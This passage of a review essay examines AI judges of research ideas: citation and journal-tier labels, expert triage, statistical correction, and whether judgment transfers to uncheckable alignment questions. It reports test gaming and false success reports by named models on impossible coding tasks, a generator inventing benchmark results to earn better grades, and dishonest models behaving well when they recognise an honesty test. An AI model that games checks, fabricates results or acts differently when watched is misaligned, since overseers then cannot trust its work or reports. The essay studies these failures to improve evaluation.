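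Kale and colleagues also trained an idea generator, again using AI models as graders. Each grader saw a generated idea next to a published idea with the same goal and judged whether the generated one was impactful by comparison. The share of ideas judged impactful by majority vote rose from 30.7% before training to 51.7% after. All three graders rated the trained generator higher, but they disagreed widely about how many of its ideas were impactful, from 19.9% for GPT-5.1 to 81.8% for GPT-4.1.

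Such training can encourage a generator to invent results. In one of their examples, the trained generator had to propose a method for telling real faces from photographs and other fakes. Its answer included a claim of state-of-the-art performance on two benchmarks, although no one had run an experiment. Kale and colleagues attribute the idea's favourable grade to its technical detail, but the invented results may also have helped. A developer using a judge of this kind should at least remove such claims before scoring.

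### The journal's tier as a label

In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) argue that citations are the wrong label for this purpose. Citations take years to accumulate and depend on the authors' networks and the journal's prestige. Reviewers also can't see them when deciding whether an idea deserves attention. Gong and colleagues propose using the tier of the journal that published the work, which records the editors' decision.

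Researchers sorted journals in eight social sciences into four tiers: exceptional, strong, fair and limited. A language model then reduced each article to a short pitch containing its research question and theoretical framing, without methods, results or names. For each field, the researchers fine-tuned small models on about 2,100 to 5,600 pitches, training them to output only the tier. All test articles appeared after June 2025.

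Guessing would score 25%. The top trained model in each field scored from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology, with economics second-highest at 69.5%. Two leading models without this training, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, averaged 34.3% and 30.9% over the eight fields. The whole set of small models cost about $80 in fees and took 72 hours on a single AI chip.

In management, Gong and colleagues also recruited 48 journal editors and editorial board members and 174 junior researchers to judge the same 120 pitches.

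| Judge | Accuracy in management |
|---|---|
| Eleven frontier models, average | 31.1% |
| Junior researchers, individually | 31.7% |
| Junior researchers, majority vote | 40.8% |
| Editors, individually | 36.2% |
| Editors, majority vote | 41.6% |
| Best trained model | 59.2% |

The editors' majority-vote figure excludes ties, so it covers only 89 pitches. Only about three editors rated each pitch, which is few for a majority vote. But all four models trained for management scored at least 55.0%, and the lead over the editors is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

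It's less clear what the editors were missing. Their agreement on the exact tier was barely above chance (0.047 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but it rose to 0.307 on a measure that gives credit for near misses. They seem to have roughly agreed on which pitches were better but drawn the boundaries between tiers in different places. The untrained models had a similar problem. Six of the eleven never put any pitch in the lowest tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of them in a single tier.

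A model that only has to pick which of two pitches comes from the higher tier doesn't need to know where the boundaries between tiers lie. On 300 such pairs, untrained models scored between 74% and 79%, about halfway from chance to perfect. Training raised GPT-4.1's score from 76.0% to 84.3%. Training evidently improved the model's sense of which pitch was better, but much of its advantage on the four-tier test came from learning where the field sets the boundaries. A laboratory that only needs a ranking would therefore gain less from training than the four-tier results suggest.

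### What a journal's tier leaves out

The case against citations also applies partly to journal tiers. A tier measures prestige, and citations influence it indirectly. In seven of the eight fields, Gong and colleagues checked the experts' proposed tiers against citation statistics and established lists of leading journals. Editors also considered methods and results, which the pitch omits, so a good question with a badly run study may end up in a low tier, and the model then learns that the question was poor. Authors also influence the label by choosing where to submit.

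Journals also publish more on some subjects and theories than others. A model could learn to recognise a journal's typical articles, then give that journal's tier. Gong and colleagues reply that untrained models would also have done well if superficial clues were enough. That argument is weak because an untrained model may detect a clue without knowing which tier it indicates, and the training examples teach that connection. Testing the model on journals left out of its training would be a better check.

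Two of their other experiments suggest what the models learned. When they cut the pitches to short statements of the idea, the trained GPT-4.1 fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, but the smaller GPT-4.1-nano fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. The smaller model seems to have relied much more on the wording or details of the framing. The management-trained GPT-4.1 averaged 37.9% on the other seven fields, a little above the untrained frontier models, so most of what it had learned was the standard of its own field.

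### Fashion and late recognition

A judge trained to predict citations has to predict how readers will behave. In one example from Tong and colleagues, their judge correctly picks a paper on a new training algorithm over one on generating training data. Its written reasons include the papers' practical relevance, "citation momentum", and a prediction that algorithms will stay useful for longer than methods of producing data. These are sensible reasons to predict more citations, but they don't depend on whether either method is sound.

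The judge's transfer to other measures can be interpreted the same way. Tong and colleagues take its success with Altmetric scores, which count mentions in news, social media and elsewhere, as a sign that it has learned a general kind of judgment. They also note that these scores measure attention rather than scientific quality. A judge that had only become better at recognising popular work would improve on both citations and Altmetric scores.

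Citation labels are also unfairly low for work whose value takes time to recognise. The counts for the 2025 papers date from July 2026, when the papers were between about 7 and 18 months old. A paper might receive no citations for eight years and then 50 in each of the next two. On the five-level scale of Kale and colleagues, it would be at the bottom level after eight years and, with an average of 10 citations per year, at the middle level after ten. A judge trained on the earlier label would learn to rate the paper's idea poorly, even though the idea had not changed. Tong and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest modelling how citations develop over time.

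Waiting longer for labels creates another problem, because standards change in the meantime. Gong and colleagues trained a model on management articles from 2015 to 2020 and tested it on articles from after June 2025. It scored 46.7%, compared with 58.3% for the same kind of model trained on recent articles. The model trained on older articles put about 50% too many pitches in the top tier, which Gong and colleagues attribute to growing competition for space in leading journals. It also had about a quarter fewer training examples, so the age of its data may not explain the whole gap.

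### Agreement with what a field does next

Researchers can also use publication records without counting citations or ranking journals. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI agents propose the kind of research that people in a field later publish. They collected papers published through 2025 in four areas of computer science, had agents write proposals from them, and compared the proposals with papers from 2026. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) describes a similar test with 624 rounds over 52 topics and up to five ranked ideas per round.

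To compare ideas, Zhong and colleagues summarise every proposal and paper under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. For each 2026 paper, a program finds the five most similar proposals, and an AI judge decides which headings at least one of them matches. Rare matches count for more. If a fraction p of the 2026 papers match another 2026 paper under a heading, that heading has the weight

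weight = −log₂ p

Among papers on machine learning systems, 28% share a problem with another paper and 4% share an approach. The weights are therefore about 1.8 for a problem and 4.6 for an approach, so matching an approach counts about two and a half times as much. A paper's score is the weight of its matched headings divided by the total weight.

Zhong and colleagues score the 2026 papers against one another and use the result as the human level. On average, the agents reached 18% of that level for ideas and 26% for the literature they cited. Writing many more proposals raised the scores only slightly. The agents often picked the same problems as people but different solutions. For example, some language models consist of many specialised parts, and fetching the right ones from storage takes time. One 2026 paper's solution was to train the model to reuse the parts already in memory. One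 agent proposed predicting which parts the model would need and loading them early, without changing the model.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents because they had only the literature up to 2025, while researchers writing in 2026 could read one another's new papers and react to the year's events. People restricted to the same literature might also fall well short of the human level.

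A proposal can also be good without resembling anything that people publish. To check whether this was true of the unmatched proposals, Zhong and colleagues had 11 experienced reviewers rate 96 proposals and 96 of the 2026 papers without knowing which were which. On a scale of 0 to 100, proposals that matched a paper averaged 39.2 overall, and those that matched none averaged 37.9. The difference was larger for expected success, where the averages were 54.2 and 46.6. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals are weaker ideas rather than overlooked opportunities.

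The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. The overall ratings were almost equal. Expected success is also a forecast, and experts made such forecasts poorly when they judged research ideas before Si and colleagues had them carried out. In addition, the reviewers thought 86% of the proposals were written by AI, compared with 39% of the papers, which could have lowered all of the proposals' ratings.

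The results for individual models are a clearer warning against rewarding agents for matching the field's next papers. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas, so this reward would have favoured it, but reviewers gave it the lowest overall rating, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched very few but had the highest rating of the six models, 46.9, close to the 49.5 for published papers. These averages cover only 16 proposals per model.

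Journal tiers may encourage conformity in the same way. Gong and colleagues warn that their models may inherit peer review's preference for incremental work and a field's dominant theories. Widespread use of these models as judges could strengthen that preference over time. If laboratories fund the proposals a model rates highly, more papers of that kind will appear and cite one another, and later models will be trained on those records. Experimental results are less affected by this feedback, since funding a method doesn't improve its score on a fixed benchmark.

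### Training on labels alone or training to reason

Some judges of research learn to give the right label without reasoning first, while others learn to reason before they answer. The table compares the two approaches for journal tiers and for the experimental results that Wen et al. and Mule et al. used as labels.

| Task | Labels alone | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Journal tier in management (chance 25%) | 55.0–59.2% | 40.3% |
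| Conference results, GPT-4.1 | 77.0% | 48.0% |
| Leaderboards, Qwen3-8B | 77.1% | 71.35% |
| Leaderboards in other fields, same Qwen3-8B judges | 45.7% | 49.1% |
| Conference results, same Qwen3-8B judges | 63.4% | 67.5% |

Labels alone did better whenever the test resembled the training data. They did worse on two tests of the Qwen3-8B judges, one on new fields and one on conference results from another team's dataset. The first gap could be due to chance, but the second probably isn't, because that test has 1,750 pairs.

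The most likely reason for GPT-4.1's result is that it was trained on poor explanations. Wen and colleagues had the model explain its predictions, then trained it on the explanations that ended in the right answer. But if a model is only guessing between two ideas, as GPT-4.1 may have been before training, half of its explanations will end in the right answer, and those will be no sounder than the rest. Mule and colleagues got a similar result when they trained Qwen3-8B on explanations from GPT-5 that reached the right answer. Qwen3-8B scored 25.5%, about the same as before, and reinforcement learning then raised its score to 68.9%.

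Gong and colleagues offer a more general explanation. They believe taste is partly tacit, so a model learns it better from examples than by putting reasons into words. In their tests, GPT-5.5 did no better with extended reasoning (31.2%) than without it (32.3%). Evidence from other tasks is mixed. On the leaderboard pairs, GPT-5 improved from 57.7% to 61.1% as its reasoning effort increased. The citation judges of Tong and colleagues also learned well while writing out their reasoning, but there was no label-only version for comparison, so it's unclear whether the reasoning helped.

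In *SciImpact* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on labels was the best judge on nearly all of seven measures of impact and in nearly all fields. The exceptions were code and physics, where the reasoning model o4-mini led. But o4-mini had no training on the task, so the fine-tuned model's overall lead mainly shows the value of having labels.

Another weakness of the comparisons is that judges that reason usually also differ in how they were trained. Judges trained on labels alone learn by fine-tuning, while most judges that reason learn by reinforcement learning, which can reward a right answer only when the model happens to produce it. Either the reasoning or the training method could explain the gap in accuracy.

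The same problem affects the cases in which reasoning seemed to help. The Qwen3-8B judge that did best on the conference results often gave superficial explanations, and it wrote less reasoning as training went on. Its advantage may therefore come from reinforcement learning rather than reasoning. Developers could test this by using reinforcement learning to train a judge that gives only a verdict, then comparing it with the other two on the same unfamiliar pairs.

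## Choosing which judgments to send to an expert

Judges trained on outcomes still make many mistakes, so a laboratory will want experts to review some of the judges' verdicts. One option is triage, in which the judge decides the cases where its confidence is high and experts decide the rest. Another is for experts to review a random sample, which measures how far off the judge's totals are.

### When a review is worth its cost

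Suppose an expert review costs $60 and a wrong verdict costs $600, because someone then wastes days on a weak idea. If the judge is right with probability p and the expert is always right, a review pays for itself when

(1 − p) × $600 > $60

The judge should therefore defer to an expert whenever its chance of being right is below 90%. At 95%, the expected cost of an error is $30, less than the $60 price of a review, so the laboratory should accept the verdict. At 80%, the expected cost is $120, twice the price of a review.

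Experts also make mistakes. If the expert is right with probability h and the judge with probability p, a review lowers the expected cost of error by (h − p) × $600, so it pays only if h is more than 10 percentage points higher than p. An expert who is right 85% of the time is worth consulting only when the judge's chance of being right is below 75%.

Triage depends on the judge's calibration because the rule requires the true probability of an error, but the laboratory sees only the judge's stated confidence. If the judge's stated confidence is 95% on cases where it is right 70% of the time, the rule still accepts every verdict, even though the expected cost of an error is $180.

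*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) tested GPT-4 as a judge on conversations in which people had compared two chatbots' answers. The target was a judge that agrees with people at least 85% of the time. Accepting GPT-4's verdicts whenever its confidence reached 85% met that target in only one of 1,000 trials.

Their alternative sets the threshold using about 500 pairs that people have already labelled. It starts with the judge's most confident verdicts and gradually lowers the threshold. At each step it calculates how high the judge's true rate of disagreement with people could plausibly be, and it stops before that figure exceeds the limit. Suppose the limit is 10% and 100 labelled pairs lie above the threshold. The method accepts the threshold if the judge disagrees with people on five or fewer of those pairs. Six is too many, because a judge with a true disagreement rate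 of 10% would produce six or fewer disagreements in about 12% of samples, and the method allows only a 10% risk of wrongly accepting a threshold.

This version met the 85% target in 91% of trials and accepted verdicts on 63% of the pairs. It also measured confidence better. Jung and colleagues showed the judge examples of several people's past choices, had it predict what each person would prefer, and averaged the predictions. For GPT-4 on one dataset, this cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from about 22 points to 9.5.

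The guarantee covers agreement with people on cases like the labelled ones. It still held when the new answers came from different chatbots, but a new research field would be a bigger change. Collecting 500 labelled pairs would take about 500 expert-hours at TASTE's rate of about one usable pair per expert-hour.

### What triage can gain

Deferral helps only if people do better than the judge on the deferred cases. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (*Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025) tested this on fact-checking, using 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Their AI rater searched the web and assessed each sentence 50 times. Its confidence was the share of assessments that gave the most common answer. When confidence was 62% or lower, the majority verdict of several human raters replaced the AI's.

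The AI alone was right on 87.7% of sentences and the human majority on 80.6%. Deferring 280 sentences (15%) to people raised the AI's accuracy by 1.6 points, to 89.3%, because people were right on 71.3% of those sentences and the AI on 60.5%. Jain and colleagues chose the threshold for deferring using the same sentences, so the gain might be slightly smaller on new ones.

Showing the human raters the evidence the AI had found raised the combined accuracy to 91.3%. When they also saw the AI's verdicts and confidence, they relied on the AI too much. Even the evidence stopped helping once the raters had more practice, so a laboratory would need to keep checking whether its form of assistance still works.

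By these figures, triage missed about 125 of the AI's roughly 236 errors. Those were on sentences the AI was confident about, which nobody reviewed. The other errors, about 111, were on deferred sentences.

### How well confidence sorts verdicts on research

The most detailed results on research come from Gong and colleagues, whose judges predict the tier of the journal that published an idea. Each judge assigns a probability to each of four tiers, and its confidence is the probability of the tier it chooses. The table shows how often the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge was right on its most confident verdicts. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points, after sorting verdicts into ten confidence bands. The last column gives the range of this error across the three judges trained in every field.

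| Field | Top 10% | Top 25% | Top 50% | All | Calibration error | Range, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 100% | 98% | 98% | 86% | 4.5 | 4.5–6.5 |
| Economics | 100% | 98% | 89% | 69.5% | 17.8 | 8.4–17.8 |
| Communication | 100% | 92% | 79% | 67.5% | 9.9 | 5.1–14.2 |
| Sociology | 95% | 94% | 83% | 63% | 8.6 | 8.6–18.0 |
| Political science | 80% | 72% | 69% | 59% | 14.7 | 7.8–14.7 |
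| Management | 100% | 73.3% | 70% | 58.3% | 14.6 | 9.6–35.8 |
| Business and finance | 95% | 80% | 67% | 53% | 21.9 | 10.3–21.9 |
| Public administration | 95% | 86% | 69% | 52.5% | 14.1 | 9.2–14.1 |

Some figures for all pitches differ from Gong and colleagues' main results by up to 2.5 points. Across the three judges and eight fields, the 10% of verdicts with the highest confidence were right 94.6% of the time.

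That tenth contains only 20 pitches in each field, except management, which has 12. A judge that gets all 20 right could have a true accuracy as low as 83%, and one that gets all 12 right could be as low as 74%. In management, accuracy also falls quickly, and the judge was right on all 12 of its most confident verdicts but only 6 of the next 12.

A judge's stated confidence can rank its verdicts usefully even when the confidence levels are inaccurate. The smallest Qwen3 judge had a calibration error of 35.8 points in management, yet it was right on 11 of its 12 most confident verdicts. A laboratory couldn't use that judge's stated confidence in the cost rule, but it could use labelled examples to set a confidence threshold, as Jung and colleagues do.

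GPT-5.5, which had no training on journal tiers, was right 32.4% of the time with a calibration error of 62.6 points. Its average confidence must therefore have been about 95%. The journal editors' confidence was also a poor guide to whether they were right. On a five-point scale, it averaged 3.58 when they were right and 3.46 when they were wrong, a difference that could be due to chance.

Agreement between judges is another possible signal. All four judges trained for management chose the same tier for 51 of the 120 pitches, and that tier was right for 36 of them (71%). Gong and colleagues emphasise that the shared verdict was right on all 14 of these pitches that came from top-tier journals. But someone sorting new pitches doesn't know which ones are top-tier, and would need to know how often a shared verdict of "exceptional" is right.

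Gong and colleagues propose sending uncertain cases to human reviewers, but they didn't test this, and in management it might lower accuracy. The Qwen3 judge in the table was right on 28 (47%) of the 60 pitches it was least confident about, while the editors' majority vote was right on 41.6% overall. Unless editors do better than usual on those 60 pitches, their verdicts would match the journal tiers less often than the judge's.

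Combining the models' judgments with the editors' could still improve accuracy. On the 89 pitches with a majority verdict, a pair of trained models scored 62.9%, but at least one of the two, the models or the editors, was right on 77.5%. To achieve that gain, the laboratory would have to know whether to trust the models or the editors on each pitch.

### Correcting the judge's totals

Sometimes a laboratory needs an overall figure, such as the share of its AI-written proposals that experts would call good. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes why such figures are hard to estimate. An LLM judge can rate every proposal, but its average may be biased, while an average from a few expert labels is noisy.

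Prediction-powered inference combines the two. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientific measurements, building on a method from survey sampling. The estimate is

judge's average over all items + average of (expert − judge) over the sample

Suppose the judge calls 40% of 10,000 proposals good. Experts review 200 of them, picked at random. On those 200, the judge calls 42% good and the experts 35%. The judge is 7 points too generous on the sample, so the corrected estimate is

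40% + (35% − 42%) = 33%

The experts' figure of 35% is probably a little high, because the sample happens to contain a larger share of proposals the judge rates highly than the full set does.

The variance of the estimate is approximately

(variance of judge's verdicts) / N + (variance of expert − judge) / n

where N is the number of items the judge rates and n is the number the experts review. With 10,000 proposals the first term is tiny, so the precision depends mostly on how consistently the judge differs from the experts. A judge that was too generous by exactly the same amount every time would be easy to correct. A judge whose errors go in both directions adds noise, and the corrected estimate can then be less precise than the experts' average alone.

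*PPI++*, a 2023 refinement, avoids most of this risk by giving the judge a weight w:

experts' average on the sample + w × (judge's average over all items − judge's average on the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the 33% above, and a weight of 0 leaves out the judge's verdicts and gives 35%. The method uses the weight that minimizes the estimate's variance. When N is much larger than n, that variance is about 1 − ρ² times the variance of the experts' average alone, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'.

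The table applies this to the example, with the judge and the experts disagreeing on either 30 or 60 of the 200 proposals.

| | Disagree on 15% | Disagree on 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Squared correlation (ρ²) | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| Standard error, experts alone | 3.4 points | 3.4 points |
| Standard error, w = 1 | 2.7 points | 3.9 points |
| Standard error, best w | 2.5 points | 3.1 points |
| Expert labels that 200 are worth | about 377 | about 232 |

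In the first case the judge nearly doubles the value of the expert labels, and in the second it adds little.

### When the judge saves almost nothing

Researchers now apply this method widely to AI judges. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) recommends using a judge only if ρ² is at least 0.4, and considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to use. Arawjo's software reports no statistics from fewer than 15 human labels.

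By this standard, current models' judgments of research proposals would save very few expert labels. When verdicts are evenly split between yes and no, the correlation ρ between the model's verdicts and the experts' is 2A − 1, where A is the share that match. The best model on TASTE matched 60% of the labels. If it did equally well at calling single proposals good or bad, ρ² would be 0.04, and adding its verdicts to 200 expert labels would be equivalent to having about 208 labels. The researchers themselves matched 77%, which gives a ρ² of 0.29. A judge would have to match the experts about 82% of the time for ρ² to reach 0.4.

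Even a good judge may not save many labels when it grades the newest models. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half. In the paper's experiments, larger savings occurred only when a leading model judged much weaker ones.

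The correction is needed even when the judge usually agrees with experts. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that agrees with experts 85% of the time can be off by 15 points in either direction if all its errors go the same way. In the example with 15% disagreement, the judge approved 22 proposals that the experts didn't, and the experts approved 8 that the judge didn't, so the errors partly cancelled and left a bias of 7 points.

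In Arawjo's simulations, statistical tests on uncorrected judge scores produced false findings. For many measures of agreement, the risk was greatest when agreement was almost perfect, plausibly because a small, steady bias looks like a real difference when the judge has little random error.

*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, a 2026 guide, explains that a poor judge makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, provided the judge's predictions are independent of the labels used for the correction. A laboratory short of labels may be tempted to train the judge on the same 200 reviews, but the judge will then look better on them than on the other 9,800 proposals, and the correction will be too small.

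The sample also has to be random, so labels from triage are unsuitable. Suppose the judge overrates proposals by 20 points on the tenth it is least sure about and by 5 points on the rest. Its average is then 6.5 points too high, but a laboratory with labels only from the uncertain tenth would subtract 20. The laboratory can correct for this by weighting the labels, as it did for rejected proposals, but only if confident cases also have some chance of review. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, a November 2026 paper, handles a related case, in which earlier comparisons between language models determine which models people compare next.

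A random audit can also reveal confident errors that triage misses. If Jain and colleagues had rechecked 100 randomly chosen sentences that the AI was confident about, they could have expected to find about eight errors.

### Hard cases and shared errors

Triage sends experts the cases on which their labels are least reliable. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human votes on each pair of chatbot answers. On pairs where the judge gave a verdict, an average of 90.2% of votes went to the majority answer, compared with 81.5% on pairs where it declined. Random votes would give 69% to 75%, so agreement on the declined pairs was at most about two-fifths of the way from chance to unanimity. The human raters in the fact-checking study also did worse on the deferred sentences than on the full set.

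Collecting more expert votes can help, but hard cases need many votes. Suppose one expert is right 80% of the time on an ordinary case and 60% of the time on a deferred one. Even if the experts' errors are independent, a deferred case needs 17 votes for the majority to be right 80% of the time. The cost rule should therefore use the expert's accuracy on deferred cases and the price of all the votes. More votes also can't settle disagreements about values.

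Such noisy labels are also unlikely to help much in retraining the judge. Ye and Benton gained nothing by selecting uncertain cases, even with a fairly consistent AI expert.

Neither triage nor auditing can detect a confident error that the experts share. Suppose the judge and the experts both prefer an idea because it is mathematically complex, but the idea would fail if tried. The judge is confident, so triage doesn't send the judgment for review. If a random audit selects it, the expert agrees with the judge and the audit records no difference.

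The corrected 33% is an estimate of the share of proposals experts would call good. If only 20% would produce useful results, having experts review 2,000 proposals instead of 200 would make the 33% estimate more precise but would not move it toward 20%.

How often judges and experts share errors probably depends on how the judge was trained. On the 89 management pitches, the pair of trained models and the editors were both wrong on 20, which is no sign of a shared bias because independent errors would produce about 19. But those models were trained on publication records rather than experts' reviews. To look for shared errors, a laboratory would have to run a random sample of the proposals on which the judge and the experts confidently agree.

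## Whether skill on checkable judgments carries over to uncheckable ones

A laboratory can carry out a sample of proposed experiments to look for errors that its judge and its experts share, but some research judgments can't be tested this way. No experiment today can show whether a future AI system will stay honest once people depend on it. For questions like this, a developer can train a judge on related questions whose answers can be checked and rely on the skill to carry over.

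Bowkis and colleagues distinguish the true task, which the developer wants done, from the training proxy, a related task that someone can grade. In their example, the true task is designing an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly, and the training proxy is predicting the results of existing honesty tests. Both involve predicting how models behave, and a system that predicts test results well may have had to learn what makes models lie, which would also help it design new tests.

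However, test results only show how models behave on those tests. Suppose 60 of 100 models are honest and 40 are dishonest. The test catches 10 of the dishonest models, while the other 30 recognise it and behave well. Even with a judge that predicts every result correctly, a developer who treats a predicted pass as a sign of honesty would be right about only 70 of the 100 models. The judge might also have learned that the 30 models are dishonest, but training doesn't particularly encourage this because the reward is the same either way. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that the proxy is no better than the tests it relies on.

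It is also hard to tell whether the skill has carried over. If nobody can grade the experiments a system designs, nobody can measure whether training on the proxy improved them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two solutions. Researchers could learn enough about generalisation to predict when a skill will carry over, or they could find better ways to grade the true task, perhaps with scalable oversight. Even slow and expensive grading would help, because a developer could use it to check the proxy and then do most of the training on the proxy.

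### Errors that reviewers tend to miss

People could still read a system's research and look for mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that these may be harder to spot than the mistakes in human research, partly because they may not resemble human mistakes. For example, an AI agent writing a test for a model might give away that it is a test, either through an obvious file name or through its writing style, since models can sometimes tell who wrote a text from subtle clues. A human reviewer wouldn't think to check the style.

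Training on human approval adds to the problem because it mainly removes the errors that reviewers notice. Suppose 100 AI-written papers contain 10 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 10 subtle errors, of which they catch 10%. They find 10 errors and miss 10. Now suppose training removes each kind of error at the rate reviewers catch it, leaving 1 obvious error and 9 subtle ones. Reviewers now find about 1.8 errors, 82% fewer than before, but miss about 8.2, only 18% fewer. If the system also writes five times as many papers, reviewers miss about 41 errors, four times as many as before training.

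AI systems may repeat one another's errors, since they often share weights and training data. Some of their arguments may rely on concepts that people can't follow. Once agents design their own measures of alignment, a flaw in one measure will affect all later research that tries to improve scores on it.

Many current errors are fairly easy to catch. Bowkis and colleagues report that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of attempts. Anyone who knows that a task is impossible can tell that a report of success is false. AI reviewers could help with less obvious errors, since in Kim and colleagues' study they sometimes raised points that no human reviewer had. But a reviewer built on the same model as the author may miss the same errors.

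### The case for expecting skill to carry over

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects broad training to solve much of this problem. In an interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), he compares reinforcement learning with pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of literary text, and its improvement on that text didn't carry over well to other kinds. GPT-2 learned from a wide range of web pages and began to generalise. Given a list of house sizes and prices, it could continue the pattern by roughly fitting a line, although it had never seen that exact task.

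Amodei sees reinforcement learning following the same path, from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks. The aim is to train the model on enough different tasks that it generalises to new ones, rather than teach it every skill separately. Amodei says that substantial generalisation from verifiable to unverifiable tasks is already visible, and is almost certain of a reliable path to the rest. The remaining doubt is about tasks such as planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental discovery like CRISPR, or writing a novel. If progress falls short, AI systems would master the verifiable tasks, and many, but not all, of their skills would carry over to unverifiable ones.

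Bowkis and colleagues answer that success at fuzzy tasks such as writing is weak evidence for this view. People can judge writing reliably, so models may write well because they were trained on similar tasks with human feedback or AI self-critique. The comparison with pretraining is also imperfect, because developers could add almost any kind of text to the training data and use each next word as the answer. They have no reliable reward for uncheckable judgments, so they can't add them to reinforcement learning in the same way.

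In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith makes a case that depends less on a general ability to transfer. Carlsmith's goal is an AI system that does alignment research at least as well as top human experts, and most of the argument first assumes that the system isn't scheming. The argument sorts research by how people evaluate it:

- In "number go up" work, a clear measurement shows whether the result is better. Reducing a model's rate of flattery on a benchmark is an example.
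- In normal science, people also have to judge whether an experiment was useful and what it means, but they can test rival interpretations with further experiments.
- In conceptual research, people can only think and argue about the work, without later seeing the answer. Philosophy is an example, and so is arguing for a safety plan that nobody can test yet.

Carlsmith counts much of alignment research as normal science and calls this part empirical alignment research. People have a good record of evaluating this kind of work in physics and biology, where experts have reached broad agreement and made clear progress. Companies also have strong reasons to automate these sciences, so they will probably put a lot of effort into evaluating research done by AI. Carlsmith warns that this effort may come too late to help with alignment, and that mistakes in other fields may matter less than mistakes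 in alignment.

Automated empirical research could then help with the conceptual part. AI researchers could run many experiments on debate and other oversight methods, study how training on one task affects behaviour on another, and examine models' internal workings. This would give people more evidence about when to trust a system whose conclusions they can't check directly. People already rely on such evidence with human colleagues, since they often have good reason to think a colleague is honestly trying to do good research. Carlsmith acknowledges that the experiments are harder to run in fields like philosophy, where correct answers are harder to get, and that they might show that even the best oversight methods are of limited use.

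Carlsmith and Bowkis et al. agree that combining the evidence on a system's safety takes judgment that experiments can't fully settle, but they disagree about how much of an obstacle this is. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that an AI researcher at the level of top experts won't require major conceptual advances, so people could do most of the remaining conceptual work themselves. Bowkis et al. think people are systematically bad at combining evidence, particularly when the findings share assumptions. If they are right, even a great deal of sound empirical work could lead to the wrong conclusion.

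### What existing tests of transfer can show

Skill carries over between some measurable tasks. Tong and colleagues' citation judges improved at predicting review scores and online attention, and also improved in fields they had not trained on. But Tong and colleagues could measure these improvements only because each target had a record to check the judges against.

Such results raise the odds of transfer to an uncheckable task, especially if the skill carries over to many different targets. But the uncheckable task may differ from all of those targets in a way that prevents transfer. For example, a judge that has only learned what people like could do well on all of Tong and colleagues' measures, but that skill wouldn't help on a question that people tend to get wrong.

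Comparing the same model on different tasks gives some idea of how uneven its skills are. Jaffe and Sherburn report that Claude Opus 4.8 ran experiments 0.84 times as efficiently as the best human attempts in TasteVal (95% interval 0.45 to 1.78), so it was roughly level with strong experts when it could see a score after each experiment. On the safety proposals of Baig and colleagues, it matched 55% of the labels, compared with 50% for guessing and 77% for other researchers. Claude Opus 5 shows a similar contrast, with an efficiency of 1.12 on four of the TasteVal tasks and 51% of labels matched on the proposals.

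The trends also differ. The leading models' efficiency on TasteVal rose roughly sixfold between December 2025 and August 2026. Among the models Baig and colleagues tested that were released over about the same period, only Fable 5 scored above chance, and it did so narrowly.

These results suggest a gap but don't show that checkability causes it. In TasteVal, a model has up to five days to devise new experiments and can learn from each result, while in TASTE it makes a single choice between existing plans after reading two short texts. TasteVal uses a measured score as its standard, while TASTE relies mainly on the preferences of three researchers. The leading models also differ, because Baig and colleagues ran their tests before Opus 5.5, the best model on TasteVal, was available. With only 92 pairs, TASTE could also miss a modest improvement.

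Jaffe and Sherburn made a better comparison by testing Opus 4.5 and Opus 5.0 on the same four tasks with the scores visible and with them hidden. Hiding the scores roughly halved both models' efficiency. Opus 5.0 was about eight times as efficient as Opus 4.5 with the scores visible and about nine times as efficient with them hidden, which supports Amodei's view. However, the estimates are rough, and the models could still try to approximate the hidden scores with their own tests. An experiment meant to reveal dishonesty may have no definite score to approximate.

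### Agents that took on researchers' own questions

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a more open-ended test. A team led from Princeton, including researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. The team calls this a shadow evaluation because the agent works on the same question as the original authors without seeing their paper. One question was about the personas language models adopt and how well developers can control them. The other was how to detect when new data differ from the data a model for tables was built to handle.

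Each agent ran on Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model credit, and further credit for experiments. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as they would for a conference, on a scale from 1 to 6. The persona paper got a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections. Before the results, the median forecast among twelve team members was a 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance.

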